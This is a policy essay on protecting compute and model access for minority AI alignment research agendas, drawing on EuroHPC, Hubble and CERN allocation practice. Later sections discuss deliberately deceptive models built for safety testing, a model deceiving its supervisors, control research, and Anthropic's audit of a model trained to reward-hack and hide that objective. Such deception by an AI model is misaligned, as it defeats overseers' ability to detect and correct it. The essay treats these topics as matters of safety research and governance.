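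If more countries join the group that hosts a machine, their contributions cannot reduce the Union's share of it. Since 2024, when EuroHPC upgrades a machine, the Union has paid the same percentage of the upgrade's cost as it paid of the original's, so it gets the same percentage of the added capacity. OpenAI's fixed promise had no such mechanism. But the rule covers only the existing machine, and the Union has to pay again for a share of the next one.

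EuroHPC's Governing Board, which represents the Union and the participating countries, decides how to use the Union's share of computing time. Most of it goes to researchers and companies that answer open calls, and outside experts rank the larger requests. Public researchers pay nothing but must publish what they learn. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), a small allocation for testing code takes two weeks from a monthly deadline. Peer review takes four months for a large request and six for the very largest. This is far quicker than the space station's five-year plans, but an AI developer's total compute can double in six months.

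EU-funded research projects that apply for AI time skip the scientific review and get priority. In a joint project, an outside funder's grant to a minority team could likewise give the team an automatic right to compute. EuroHPC is only a partial precedent, because the Union provides both the grants and the computing time.

### How the AI amendments changed priorities

The first amendment, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024), created "AI factories", supercomputing centres with staff and services for AI developers. Machines built or upgraded for AI must be used primarily to develop large general-purpose models and new AI applications. The Governing Board must give start-ups and small companies dedicated access to these machines.

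The access policy set aside up to 30 percent of EuroHPC's computing time for AI innovation in industry and up to 25 percent for AI in science. On a machine where EuroHPC has half the time, these limits equal 15 and 12.5 percent of the machine's total time. Small companies can get modest amounts on a first-come, first-served basis, and only large requests go to a panel of experts. Slides by EuroHPC JU (2026) describe these routes as a way to prioritise start-ups and other small or growing companies.

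The policy's "up to" wording makes both percentages ceilings, so EuroHPC could give AI science 5 percent and still comply. The ceilings are a kind of guarantee for everyone else, since the two AI categories together cannot take more than 55 percent. A charter that promised minority teams "up to 5 percent" would guarantee them nothing, whereas a rule limiting the main programme to 95 percent would at least stop it from using all the chips.

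These changes did not affect the Union's overall share. The 50 percent ceiling is in the Regulation, which only the Council can amend, but board policy mostly determines how time is divided among kinds of user. The Regulation requires the board to monitor how much time each category receives and allows it to adjust the amounts. A minority team in a joint project would depend on this kind of division, so a treaty would have to protect the team's share as well as the total for research.

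The 2024 amendment also limits access to these machines to proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with Union values. Some alignment research could have trouble meeting this test. Researchers sometimes train a deliberately deceptive model to find out whether their methods would catch it, and a hostile reviewer could object that the model is untrustworthy even though its purpose is safety research.

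The second amendment, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), provides for much larger "AI gigafactories" run by consortia that can include private companies. The Council expects the next generation of frontier models to need at least three to four times as many processors as the largest AI factories have. Since EuroHPC expects those factories to have around 25,000 each, a gigafactory would have at least 75,000 to 100,000. The Union pays up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment and gets computing time in proportion. At 17 percent, its share of a gigafactory would be equivalent to 12,750 to 17,000 processors, at least as many as the 12,500 in half of a large AI factory.

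This amendment also contains EuroHPC's closest equivalent to a guaranteed allocation. The board must reserve computing resources in each gigafactory for Union-funded research projects, with "guaranteed availability and scheduling priority". The board sets the conditions of access by a special majority, which requires the agreement of the Union and of at least 55 percent of the member states involved, representing at least 65 percent of the total population of all the states involved.

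However, the amendment does not fix the size of the reservation, and the board could make it very small. The board must also correct any serious imbalance between types of user, but it measures imbalance relative to demand. An unpopular agenda has few researchers, who submit few requests, so the board could judge it well served even if it received almost no computing time.

### Time without a competition

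Projects that the Union considers strategic can get time without answering a call for proposals. The main example is Destination Earth, an EU programme to build a detailed digital replica of the planet. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) gives it 5 percent of EuroHPC's time on five supercomputers, which is half of the 10 percent available for strategic projects. EuroHPC has half the time on LUMI, so Destination Earth gets 2.5 percent of that machine's total time.

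The decision involved several people outside the project. Destination Earth applied on 1 October 2024. EuroHPC's Executive Director assessed the request's relevance, the European Commission agreed that the project was strategic, and the Executive Director then assessed the request technically. The Governing Board approved a two-year allocation on 27 November, eight weeks after the request. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists a later decision endorsing access for 2027 and 2028.

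Destination Earth may also use the other half of the strategic time until another strategic project needs it. A joint AI project could adopt this rule for idle chips. If a minority team had no experiment ready, the main programme could borrow the team's chips and return them when the team asked. The team would keep its entitlement, and managers would have less reason to complain about waste.

A harsher condition lets EuroHPC reduce Destination Earth's allocation if the project does not use all its computing time. That is reasonable for a large programme that already has software and staff, but not for a new team that has not yet hired engineers.

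### What the Union can claim in an emergency

Emergency access works differently. Under the Council of the European Union's 2021 Regulation, the Executive Director "shall grant direct access" when the Union requests it on any of these grounds:

- an initiative that the Union considers essential for health, climate or other crucial emergency services
- an emergency or crisis that governments have to manage
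- a case that the Union considers essential for its security and defence

The first and third grounds depend on what the Union "considers essential", so the body that wants the computing time also judges whether its reason is good enough. The word "shall" leaves the Executive Director little room to refuse. But she cannot start the process herself, which is a real protection because someone other than the manager of the machines must declare the emergency. If the leaders of a joint AI project could invoke the clause themselves, the same people would want the chips, declare the emergency and reassign the compute.

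The Regulation does not limit the amount or duration of emergency access, and it does not require notice or repayment. Its preamble allows such access on a "temporary or permanent basis". The Governing Board must define the detailed conditions and could include limits, but a later board could relax them without the Council's approval.

The emergency clause is in an article on the Union's own access time, so it presumably doesn't apply to the host countries' time. On LUMI, that would exempt at least half the machine. An emergency clause in a joint project could likewise apply only to the leadership's share of the compute, but the leaders would argue that their share might not be enough.

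EuroHPC's earlier access policy was narrower. According to Axner's description of the March 2021 version, the board could grant a "small percentage" of computing time to strategic projects or in an emergency without a call for proposals. Four months later, the new Regulation gave the Union a direct claim to computing time without specifying a percentage. In 2026 the Council removed the requirement that EuroHPC's machines focus on civilian applications but left the emergency clause unchanged.

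### Computers for COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is one reason the Council gives for investing in supercomputers. The 2021 Regulation's preamble describes how researchers used them to look for treatments, predict the spread of the virus and plan the distribution of medical supplies.

In the United States, the White House, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and IBM set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium in about a week in March 2020. Government laboratories, universities and technology companies volunteered time on machines they already ran, and experts matched research proposals to suitable machines. The machines' combined capacity was about 330 petaflops at the start and later about 600, when the consortium had 43 members. For comparison, Axner gives 249 petaflops for Leonardo, one of EuroHPC's largest supercomputers. Researchers got much less than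 the full 600 petaflops because members shared time on their machines rather than handing them over.

The arrangement was fast because nobody had to establish a legal power to take computing time. A member could offer idle capacity, use time its director had held in reserve, or make other users wait. The treatment of displaced projects therefore varied by computing centre. Researchers who lost their place in the queue could ask their own centre for the time back, but the consortium had no obligation to compensate them.

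In October 2021 a White House blueprint proposed turning this improvised effort into a National Strategic Computing Reserve, a standing coalition of computer owners and technical experts that the government could mobilise in a crisis under agreements made beforehand. These agreements would make the capacity more dependable and let each owner decide before a crisis which work to interrupt first, instead of interrupting whoever was easiest to displace at the time.

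A joint project could not count on many volunteers, because it would own most of the relevant chips, but it could prepare its own list of chips to reassign in an emergency. Suppose the project with a million chips always keeps 100,000 of them on work that can stop at short notice, such as generating training data or running routine tests. In an emergency, it could use those chips, twice as many as in the minority reserve, before taking any from minority teams.

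### The terms of a preemption clause

| Term | EuroHPC, strategic projects | EuroHPC, emergencies | 2020 consortium | Possible clause for a joint project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Project is strategic for the Union | Emergency, crisis, security or defence | COVID-19 research | Dangers named in the charter |
| Decider | Governing Board, after the Commission's opinion | The Union | Each member, for its own machines | Leadership for 7 days, then members by two thirds |
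| Maximum size | 10% of EuroHPC's time | None in the Regulation | Whatever members offer | Same percentage cut as the flagship run |
| Time limit | Two years, renewable | None in the Regulation | Up to each member | 30 days in any year |
| Notice | Eight weeks from request to decision in 2024 | None in the Regulation | Up to each member | 24 hours, with written reasons |
| Restoration | Not needed, because the share is known in advance | None in the Regulation | Up to each member | The lost percentage, within a year |

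The figures in the last column are illustrations. A list of triggers for a seizure could include the theft of the project's weights, a model operating outside the project's control, or a serious attack on hospitals or power supplies. The list should leave out delays to the flagship model, since those will happen almost every year. Members can't foresee every emergency, so they could allow a seizure for an unlisted reason if two thirds of them agreed.

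Letting the leadership seize the minority teams' compute for up to seven days on its own authority would allow it to act at once. If it used the whole week without good reason, the teams would lose 1.9 percent of their annual compute. Any longer seizure would need two thirds of the members' votes.

Emergency claims need a limit on the total number of days per year. If a clause allowed 90 days for each emergency but didn't limit the number of emergencies, leaders could take the chips for 90 days, return them for a day or so and take them again. The teams would then have their compute for about five days a year.

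Advance notice would save little computing work. Suppose a minority team trains a model on its 10,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every six hours. A sudden interruption would destroy an average of three hours of work, or 30,000 chip-hours, about 0.03 percent of the team's annual allocation. Notice is more useful for giving the team a chance to object and giving the members written reasons they can check later.

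### Repaying what was taken

If the leadership took the whole reserve of 50,000 chips for 90 days, the minority teams would lose 108 million of their 438 million chip-hours for that year, or about a quarter. Each of the five teams would lose 21.6 million.

The project then returns the 108 million chip-hours over another 90 days, on top of the teams' normal allocation. How much this makes up for the loss depends on how much the project has grown.

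| Project's size at repayment | Share of compute taken | Share repaid with the same chip-hours | Chip-hours needed to repay the full share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million chips | 5% | 5% | 108 million |
| 2 million chips | 5% | 2.5% | 216 million |
| 4 million chips | 5% | 1.25% | 432 million |

If the project repays the same number of chip-hours after its total compute has doubled, the teams regain only half the share they lost. If its compute doubled every six months, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2024 and 2025, repayment a year later would restore a quarter. To restore the full share, the project would have to repay the chip-hours it took multiplied by the ratio of its new total compute to its old total.

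The original number of chip-hours would be enough for some researchers, because an experiment that needed 20 million before the seizure will usually need no more afterwards. The percentage matters more when the research has to keep up with the flagship. If a team wants to retrain the project's newest model, and each new model takes twice as much compute to work with, the same chip-hours cover half as much of the experiment each time.

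Returning only the number of chip-hours borrowed would also reward the leadership for borrowing. In the earlier example, adding the whole reserve to the flagship run finished the run about eight days early. Suppose the next flagship run uses twice as many chips, a million, for 90 days. Returning the borrowed chip-hours out of that run would delay it by about four days, so the leadership would still gain about four days overall. Returning the full share would delay it by about eight days, leaving no net gain.

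Even if the teams are fully compensated, their results arrive months late. Gan's model, described earlier, suggests that this delay could be harmful, because knowledge gained early reduces risk over the whole remaining period. A charter could require extra compensation that increases with the length of the delay. The extra amount should be modest, though, because leaders might otherwise hesitate to use the clause when they needed it.

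### When every chip is needed

Some emergencies would justify giving up the reserve. Suppose a criminal group steals a powerful model and uses it to attack hospital computers. The joint project could run thousands of copies of its own best model to find and repair the weaknesses before the attackers reached them, and the reserve's fifty thousand chips would run many of those copies. If a charter kept those chips on long-term research while hospitals were offline, people would be right to break it, and they probably would.

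The opposite danger, that the leadership interrupts minority research too readily, is at least as plausible. A leadership that thinks little of a minority agenda sees little loss in interrupting it. In a race with a rival country, nearly every month can look like an emergency, and secrecy may prevent the members from checking whether it is one. If the project adopted EuroHPC's rule with "the leadership" in place of "the Union", the rule would not stop such a leadership, because its own opinion would be enough to justify the interruption.

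The size of the reserve can help the members tell the two situations apart. The reserve is 5 percent of the project's chips, so taking all of it would increase the compute for everything else by only 5.3 percent. Leaders who really needed every chip would first stop the flagship run, which uses ten times as many chips as the reserve. If the clause allowed them to cut the reserve only by the same percentage as the flagship run, they could not use an emergency to move chips from the reserve to that run. They could still respond to the attack on the hospitals by stopping both.

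This proportional rule fails if the flagship run is itself the response to the emergency. For example, the members might learn that a hostile state was weeks away from a much more powerful model, and they could reasonably want to use every chip for their own model. A two-thirds vote could suspend the rule in that case, which would at least force the leadership to persuade somebody outside the project.

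Some emergencies are a reason to give minority teams more compute. If a model begins to deceive its supervisors in a way that the project's main theory ruled out, the theory may be wrong, and the researchers who doubted it would be among the people most likely to understand the problem. If the leadership had a general power to seize the compute reserved for minority teams, it could use that compute to repair the approach that had just failed.

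### OpenAI's 2026 pause and the loss of model access

Leaders can also stop research without taking away any chips. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training, evaluation and inference (running a finished model) that involved tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI defined tool use broadly, and tools here include web browsers and programs that let a model run code.

OpenAI defined the paused work by model and activity, regardless of the researcher's purpose. The wording has no exemption for safety research, and the evaluations it lists are often safety research themselves. OpenAI may still have allowed some safety work in practice, but the safest reading is that safety researchers had no general exemption to rely on.

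Such a pause would affect some alignment agendas far more than others. Control researchers need a model that can use tools, whereas interpretability researchers could continue much of their work on a model that only answers questions. Agent foundations researchers might barely be affected. All three groups could keep their full quota of chips, but control researchers would have to use theirs on older models or models they had trained themselves.

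There is a good argument against a blanket exemption. A dangerous model can escape from a safety experiment as well as from a training run, whatever the researcher's intentions. Exempting anything called "safety research" would also tempt managers to relabel other work.

But a complete ban on experiments during a pause could delay the work needed to end it. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Control researchers need the current model to design and test such safeguards. A charter could let a few experiments continue on a cluster with no outside connections, if someone other than the research director approved them. The same conditions should apply to the leadership's favoured alignment teams, so that a pause could not stop only their critics' work.

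The charter would also need to stop the teams' allocations from running down during a pause. EuroHPC grants its regular allocations for one year, so a researcher who could not use the machine for 90 days would lose about a quarter of her project time. Under a rule like Destination Earth's, which lets managers reduce an allocation that a project does not fully use, the leadership could also cite the chips she left idle during the pause as a reason to cut her quota.

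## Who decides: how Hubble telescope time is divided

Rules on notice and repayment protect compute that a team already has, but someone first has to decide which teams receive any. Astronomers have decades of experience with that problem, because every year they ask for far more time on the Hubble Space Telescope than it can provide. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs Hubble's science programme, has divided the time in three ways: by competitive review, by guarantees to scientists who helped develop the telescope, and at its director's discretion.

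### Three routes to the telescope

STScI counts Hubble time in orbits of the Earth, which take about 95 minutes each. *HST Cycle 33* (STScI, 2025) reports that astronomers asked for 17,647 orbits in that year's competition and received 2,731, or 15.5 percent. The institute accepted 151 of 800 proposals. For the 2026 competition, *HST Cycle 34* (Hamanowicz, 2026) reports requests for 20,487 orbits, about 7.5 times the supply. Time on the newer James Webb Space Telescope is harder to get. *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (STScI, 2026) reports that 225 of 2,568 observing proposals succeeded, or 8.8 percent.

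STScI's *HST Proposal Selection Procedures* explains how the competition works. Eight panels each cover a broad field, such as galaxies or exoplanets. Reviewers give each proposal three equally weighted grades, for its importance within its own narrow specialty, its importance outside it, and whether it needs Hubble and is likely to work. Each panel ranks its proposals and recommends them from the top until it runs out of orbits. A separate committee judges the largest proposals, and the director makes the final decision.

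Reviewers must accept or reject a proposal as it stands, without trimming the number of orbits requested. A joint AI project should copy this rule, because an experiment given half the compute it needs may produce no result. STScI also stops large and small proposals from competing for the same orbits. For Cycle 34, it planned about 1,350 orbits for small programmes, 675 for medium ones and 675 for large ones (*Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 34*).

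The rule for dividing orbits among panels would suit a minority agenda less well. Each panel's pool is proportional to the orbits that astronomers request in its field. If a joint project divided its 50,000 reserved chips that way, an agenda that accounted for 2 percent of the chips requested would get 1,000, and its supporters would have reason to ask for more than they needed.

Guaranteed time rewarded people for their work on the telescope. The astrophysicist John Bahcall held some, and his paper with Schneider, *Simulations of HST Observations of Globular Clusters*, covers only their own guaranteed observations, to avoid intruding on programmes that others might propose. Astronauts installed Hubble's last new instruments in 2009, so guaranteed time now matters mainly for newer telescopes. On Webb, it made up about 16 percent of the observing time in the first three years. In an AI project,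 a similar reward would favour control and interpretability teams, who build tools that other people use, over agent foundations researchers.

The director may reserve up to 10 percent of Hubble's time, according to STScI's *HST Cycle 32 Director's Discretionary Time Submission*. Most awards are small and go to observations that nobody could have proposed in the last competition and that cannot wait for the next. Directors also use the time for larger projects. STScI's *James Webb Space Telescope Director's Discretionary Time* describes one, a search for atmospheres on rocky planets that will take about 500 hours on Webb and 250 orbits on Hubble. The director, Jennifer Lotz, approved it on the recommendation of a working group.

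### The Hubble Deep Field

The best-known use of director's time began with a disagreement about whether Hubble would see much in an apparently empty piece of sky. In April 1990, just before the launch, Bahcall and his colleagues published detailed simulations in *What the longest exposures from the Hubble Space Telescope will reveal*. They concluded that Hubble's planned observations would show fewer galaxies in a given area than the best images from the ground already did. Hubble would show about as many only if galaxies became smaller with distance as fast as the existing data allowed.

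In 1995 Robert Williams, then STScI's director, proposed pointing Hubble at one such patch for about 150 orbits. *When Hubble Stared at Nothing for 100 Hours* (Drake, 2015) quotes him as later saying that the allocation committee "would never have approved such a long, risky project". Colleagues warned him that the distant galaxies would be too faint, and that the public would not forgive another failure so soon after astronauts had repaired the telescope's faulty optics. In a discussion published by the Japanese research institute Kavli IPMU, Williams recalled that two leading astrophysicists had tried to dissuade him.

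Hubble took 342 exposures over ten days in December 1995. The combined image contained more than 3,000 galaxies, and astronomers raised their estimate of the number in the universe fivefold, to 50 billion. Many of the most distant ones were small and irregular, unlike galaxies nearby. The pessimists had predicted that a longer exposure would show little more detail, because they assumed distant galaxies were diffuse. Steven Beckwith, a later director, said in Astronomy (2005) that this prediction was "dead wrong". Robert Kirshner, who had opposed the project, told Drake that Williams had been right.

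The details weaken the case that one brave person with 10 percent of the time is better than a committee. By 1995 Williams had evidence that Bahcall had lacked. *The Hubble Deep Field Observations*, by Williams, Blacker and colleagues, describes images from the repaired telescope that already showed the structure of some very distant galaxies. Williams also took advice. *Hubble Deep Field* lists several requirements that the planners agreed on for any deep image, and an advisory committee recommended that he image one "typical" field.

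People remember the Deep Field partly because it worked. Nobody has compiled a list of the director's awards that found nothing, so one success doesn't show how often directors choose better than panels. But it is evidence that a panel's judgement can change once somebody has allocated time for a first attempt. In 2025 the ordinary competition awarded 124 orbits to a programme called "The HyperDeep Ultraviolet Field".

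The larger problem with applying this example to a joint AI project is that Williams was in charge. He used his discretion to protect an idea he liked from colleagues who doubted it, whereas a minority agenda needs protection from the person in charge. Giving the project's chief executive 10 percent of the compute to award as she pleased would add to the power she already had. The closer equivalent would be to give that share to a separate director whom she could neither appoint nor dismiss.

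### Hiding applicants' names

Reviewers may favour people they know, even when no single person decides. Reid (2014), in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, found that proposals led by men had a higher success rate in all eleven Hubble competitions studied. The overall rates were 23.5 percent for men and 18.6 percent for women, according to Berkowitz (2021), in *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*.

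STScI first tried to make the lead applicant less conspicuous, but these steps had no significant effect, according to Sembach (2021) in *STScI Dual-Anonymous Peer Reviews*. In 2018 the institute removed all names and told applicants to describe their earlier work without identifying it as their own. The table gives Sembach's figures for successful proposals led by someone who had never led one before.

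| Competition | What reviewers could see | Accepted proposals with a first-time leader |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle 21 | Leader's name | 7% |
| Cycles 22 and 23 | Leader's name, but not on the front page | 6% and 7% |
| Cycle 24 | Leader's initials and surname | 2% |
| Cycle 25 | Team in alphabetical order, leader not marked | 6% |
| Cycle 26 | No names | 15% |
| Cycle 27 | No names | 28% |
| Cycle 28 | No names | 33% |

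The increase has lasted. In Cycle 33, 41 of the 136 successful leaders, or 30 percent, were new.

The effect on women is smaller and less certain. *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2019) reports that in the first anonymous competition, women had a higher success rate than men for the first time in 18 years, 8.7 percent compared with 8.0 percent. But only 40 proposals succeeded, 12 of the 138 led by women and 28 of the 351 led by men, so one fewer success for women would have erased their lead. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) notes that men again did better in the next three competitions. Sembach puts the average gap at 5 percentage points before full anonymity and 1 point in the first three competitions after it.

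Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, analysed 15,545 applications and found that the gender gap shrank from about 5 points to about 2 after STScI began hiding names. They compared different years rather than assigning proposals at random. Only the last of their five "after" competitions was fully anonymous, so their result is hard to reconcile with Sembach's view that the partial steps achieved little.

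Johnson and Kirk also observed the panels. In Cycles 24 and 25, reviewers' private grades showed no systematic difference between proposals from men and women, but the final results did. About 60 percent of the conversations they observed in Cycle 25 touched on the team's qualifications, past work or citations. Strolger and Natarajan (2019) conclude in *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation* that the bias entered during discussion. STScI now has an observer in each panel who can stop a conversation about the applicants. Reviewers see a statement of the team's expertise only after they have ranked the science, and then judge whether the team is qualified. By February 2021 they had found no team unqualified.

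A joint project could easily adopt all of this, and Australia's national computing centre has tried anonymous review for supercomputer time. Anonymous review would probably help a young researcher with no reputation, but it would do little for an unpopular idea, because a reviewer who thinks agent foundations is a waste of chips can recognise an agent foundations proposal without a name on it.

### Do experts penalise unfamiliar ideas?

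Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested this directly in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They ran a real competition for medical research grants at a leading university, with 150 proposals and 142 expert reviewers. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without knowing who had written them, which gave 2,130 scores in total. To measure each proposal's novelty, the researchers counted how many pairs of its standard medical keywords had never appeared together in earlier publications.

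Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The second result is the opposite of what favouritism would predict. Specialists may notice more flaws in work they know well. In a joint project, a panel of control researchers might therefore judge a control proposal more harshly than a panel of interpretability researchers would.

The experiment can't show that the grant reviewers were wrong, since new combinations of ideas may fail more often. Journal reviewers, unlike the grant reviewers, seem to favor novelty. In a study of about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues found that the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth (*Is novel research worth doing?*, 2022). One plausible explanation is that journal reviewers can see results, whereas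 grant reviewers have to judge a proposal. A request for compute is also a proposal, so the grant experiment is the better guide.

Panels may also be unable to make the fine distinctions that scarce resources require. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Different reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more similar than ratings of different applications. This suggests that ranking several good proposals is partly a matter of luck. The study doesn't show that reviewers can't tell good work from bad, because all 25 applications had eventually won funding.

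Some funders use chance deliberately. New Zealand's Health Research Council draws the winners of its "explorer grants" at random from the proposals that meet its requirements. Liu, Choy and colleagues, in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), surveyed applicants and found that 63 percent of respondents favoured the lottery for these grants. Only 39 percent of the people they contacted replied, and the survey did not measure whether the lottery chose better research.

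### CERN's way of dividing computing

Physicists at CERN divide computing without asking a panel to choose between rival research programmes. ATLAS and CMS, two of the four main experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, search for many of the same particles with different detectors, so that each can check the other's discoveries. Data centres around the world provide the enormous amounts of computing and storage that both experiments need.

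Under the memorandum of understanding for the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, each experiment estimates its computing needs for the coming years. A Computing Resources Scrutiny Group of independent experts checks the estimates against the data the experiment expects to collect and the computing it used in the past year. The group reports to a board of the national agencies that pay for the machines, and the agencies then pledge capacity. Each experiment decides which of its physicists get the computing.

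Hubble's panels judge proposals against each other, while the scrutiny group checks only whether an experiment needs what it has requested. The group doesn't have to decide whether ATLAS or CMS has the better approach, because CERN approved both long ago. A joint AI project could separate the decisions in the same way. One body would admit an agenda to the reserve, and another would check its requests for waste without reconsidering whether its theory is right.

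The method works less well when nobody can predict how much computing the work will need. An experiment at the collider can estimate this from the number of collisions it plans to record, but an alignment team may discover in March that the experiment it planned for June is pointless. ATLAS and CMS also each have thousands of members and many national funders, so neither resembles an unpopular team of six. Finally, a scrutiny group cannot help a research agenda that has not been accepted.

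### Five possible allocators

| Who allocates the reserve | Who would probably capture it | Agendas most likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| The project's leadership | Managers of the flagship run and their preferred alignment teams | Those that treat the main approach as unsound |
| An expert panel | The majority of the field, which supplies most of the experts | Unfamiliar ones with few established researchers |
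| A single independent director | Whoever appoints her, or her former colleagues | Any that she finds unconvincing |
| Representatives of member states | National companies and laboratories | Those with no national sponsor or quick practical benefit |
| A lottery among qualified proposals | Whoever sets the entry test, and groups that can enter many times | Those that need compute for several years in a row |

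The leadership should be able to give evidence to the allocator, but it should not decide the allocation itself. Its one advantage as allocator is that it knows the project's models and can tell which questions are urgent, but the reserve exists because the leadership may misjudge their urgency. OpenAI's Superalignment team had to ask the executives who controlled the ordinary budget for compute, and those executives routinely turned it down.

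An expert panel would use that evidence better than the other outsiders, but a majority vote is a poor way to protect a minority. Suppose 20 percent of qualified experts think an agenda deserves support, and the project picks a panel of nine qualified experts at random. The chance that at least five of them support the agenda is about 2 percent. The chance that a single director picked the same way would support it is 20 percent, ten times as high, but an unsympathetic director could shut it out for her whole term.

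A minority agenda is much more likely to get chips if the panel's members don't have to agree. If an agenda has 20 percent support, the chance that at least one of the nine members is sympathetic is 87 percent. If each member could award a ninth of the 50,000 reserved chips alone, about 5,600, most agendas with that much support would find a backer. Members could pool their chips for a larger experiment. Some research funders use a milder version called a "golden ticket", which lets a reviewer fund one proposal that the others dislike. These odds depend on how the project chooses the panel. If the research director picks nine people who share her views, the chance that any of them will support an agenda she rejects falls to zero.

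Representatives of member states would be harder for the leadership to control, but few of them could judge the science. They would rely on advisers at home, many of whom would work for national laboratories that wanted the chips for themselves. Agent foundations researchers would have particular trouble getting compute, since a minister can't easily explain to voters what they have produced. Letting each state choose the research for its own share, as on the space station, would at least avoid deciding every allocation by a single majority vote.

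A lottery is the only one of the five in which an idea's popularity has no effect once the proposal qualifies. Suppose 20 proposals qualify each year for five awards of 10,000 chips. Each has a 25 percent chance, so a team that enters every year has a 68 percent chance of winning at least once in four years. Its chance of winning two years in a row is about 6 percent, which makes it hard to hire engineers or finish a long project. If the favoured agenda's teams add 20 qualifying proposals by splitting up their work, everyone else's chance halves. The project could prevent this by drawing an agenda first and then a team within it, though someone would have to decide what counts as a separate agenda.

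A mixture seems safer than any one of these. The nine panellists could each award a share of 30,000 chips after reading proposals without names. An independent director could award 10,000 for urgent or unusually risky work. A lottery could divide the last 10,000 into ten awards of 1,000 chips for six months, for teams that have never had any. Anyone who wanted to exclude an agenda completely would then have to capture all three processes. However, awards would be smaller, and a team that needed 30,000 chips at once would have to persuade every panellist or borrow from other teams.

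### Who counts as a minority, and for how long

The allocator can't protect minority agendas without a way to recognise them. It could use the scheduler's records, and count an agenda as neglected if it had received less than, say, 5 percent of the project's ordinary alignment compute over the past year. This is a better test than leaving the decision to the leadership, who could describe a favoured team as neglected, or to the researchers themselves, nearly all of whom would claim to be.

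The leadership could still exploit this test. If a favoured interpretability team uses 10,000 chips from the ordinary budget, the leadership could cut that to zero, send the team to the reserve and move the chips to the flagship run. The reserve would be fully used, but no additional alignment research would take place. Looking back over a whole year makes this swap slower and more obvious, but it would also make a team that had really lost the leadership's support, as Superalignment did, wait months for help. The allocator should be able to waive the wait if the leadership has publicly abandoned the agenda.

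Researchers could also divide one agenda into several small ones, each below 5 percent. To count as separate, an agenda should make a different prediction about how models will behave or fail, and its supporters should name an experiment that could test it. Theorists may need a looser requirement, since they tend to do badly in reviews of computing requests and may have only a mathematical question. The allocator can then check only whether an agenda meets the requirement, as Hubble's reviewers do with expertise, without ranking it against the others.

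Removing a team needs as much care as admitting one. Good reasons would be that the team did not run the tests it had promised, concealed results, or turned out to be wrong by its own stated standard. A failed experiment is not enough, because the team may have learned something important from it. The leadership may want the chips, and the original allocator may want to defend her choice, so neither is well placed to judge. Three reviewers could decide by majority, one named by the leadership, one by the team and one by the project's members. The chips should go to another minority agenda, never to the main programme, so that the leadership gains no compute from a removal.

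Even so, guaranteed compute may preserve bad research. Most experts are sceptical of most minority agendas for good reasons, and a team with guaranteed chips can ignore criticism that would otherwise force it to improve. Established minority teams can also keep out new ones. If five teams hold the whole reserve permanently, a sixth with a better idea is no better off than it would be without the guarantee.

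Reviews at fixed intervals reduce this problem, but they can also remove the right agenda. Suppose the reserve supports ten agendas, one right and nine mistaken. At the end of each 18-month term, each mistaken agenda has a 60 percent chance of being removed, and the right one has a 20 percent chance. After two reviews, an average of 1.4 mistaken agendas remain, and there is a 36 percent chance that the project has dropped the right one.

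More lenient reviewers would keep the right agenda more often but waste more chips on the others. The whole reserve is 5 percent of the project's compute, so some waste is acceptable, and reviewers who are unsure should probably renew a team for another term. They should be stricter with a team that avoids testing its own theory, because it would give the leadership no new reason to change its mind while using chips that another minority team could have used.

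## Access to model weights and checkpoints: Anthropic's hidden-objective audits

A minority team with 10,000 chips still needs a model to run on them. If it can only send questions to the project's newest model and read the replies, much of alignment research is out of its reach. Experiments in which auditors search a model for a flaw that other researchers planted provide some evidence of the value of deeper access.

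### What each kind of access makes possible

| Access | What the team can do | Research that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | Send prompts and read the answers | Testing whether a monitoring system catches the current model's harmful actions |
| The model's reasoning | Read the text the model writes before it answers | Finding out whether a plan missing from the answer appears in the reasoning |
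| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on new examples | Making a deceptive version of the current model to test detection methods |
| Activations | Record the numbers the model computes as it processes text | Looking for internal signs of deception |
| Weights | Alter any part of the model or retrain copies of it | Inventing methods that the developer's own tools don't support |
| Checkpoints and training data | Compare stages of training and look up what the model learned from | Tracing a behaviour to the training that caused it |

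A developer can grant most of these separately. For example, it can fine-tune a model for outsiders or send them the model's activations without giving them the weights.

Control researchers can do a lot by querying a model and reading its reasoning, provided the model is current and can use tools. Interpretability researchers need at least the activations. Some research agendas don't need the deepest access, but a team that thinks the project's training method is wrong needs all of it, because it has to retrain the model differently.

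Checkpoints make such retraining feasible. In the earlier example, a team with 10,000 chips could not repeat the whole flagship run. But if the team objects only to the last 5 percent of the training, it can start from a checkpoint saved just before that stage. Its own version of the stage would take 54 million chip-hours, or about seven and a half months on its chips.

### Four teams and a planted objective

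In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the best-known test of whether auditors can find a model's flaw without being told what it is. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or earning high scores in training in ways its designers did not intend, and then to conceal this objective when questioned. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four human teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it.

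The result shows that people can discover a hidden objective without being told what it is, but it is weak evidence about how often they would succeed. If each team had an even chance, at least three of the four would succeed 31 percent of the time. Teams also differ in skill, so four of them can't show precisely how much any one kind of access contributed. The researchers also planted the objective deliberately, in a model much less capable than today's best. An objective picked up by accident in ordinary training might be more diffuse, and a more capable model might hide it better.

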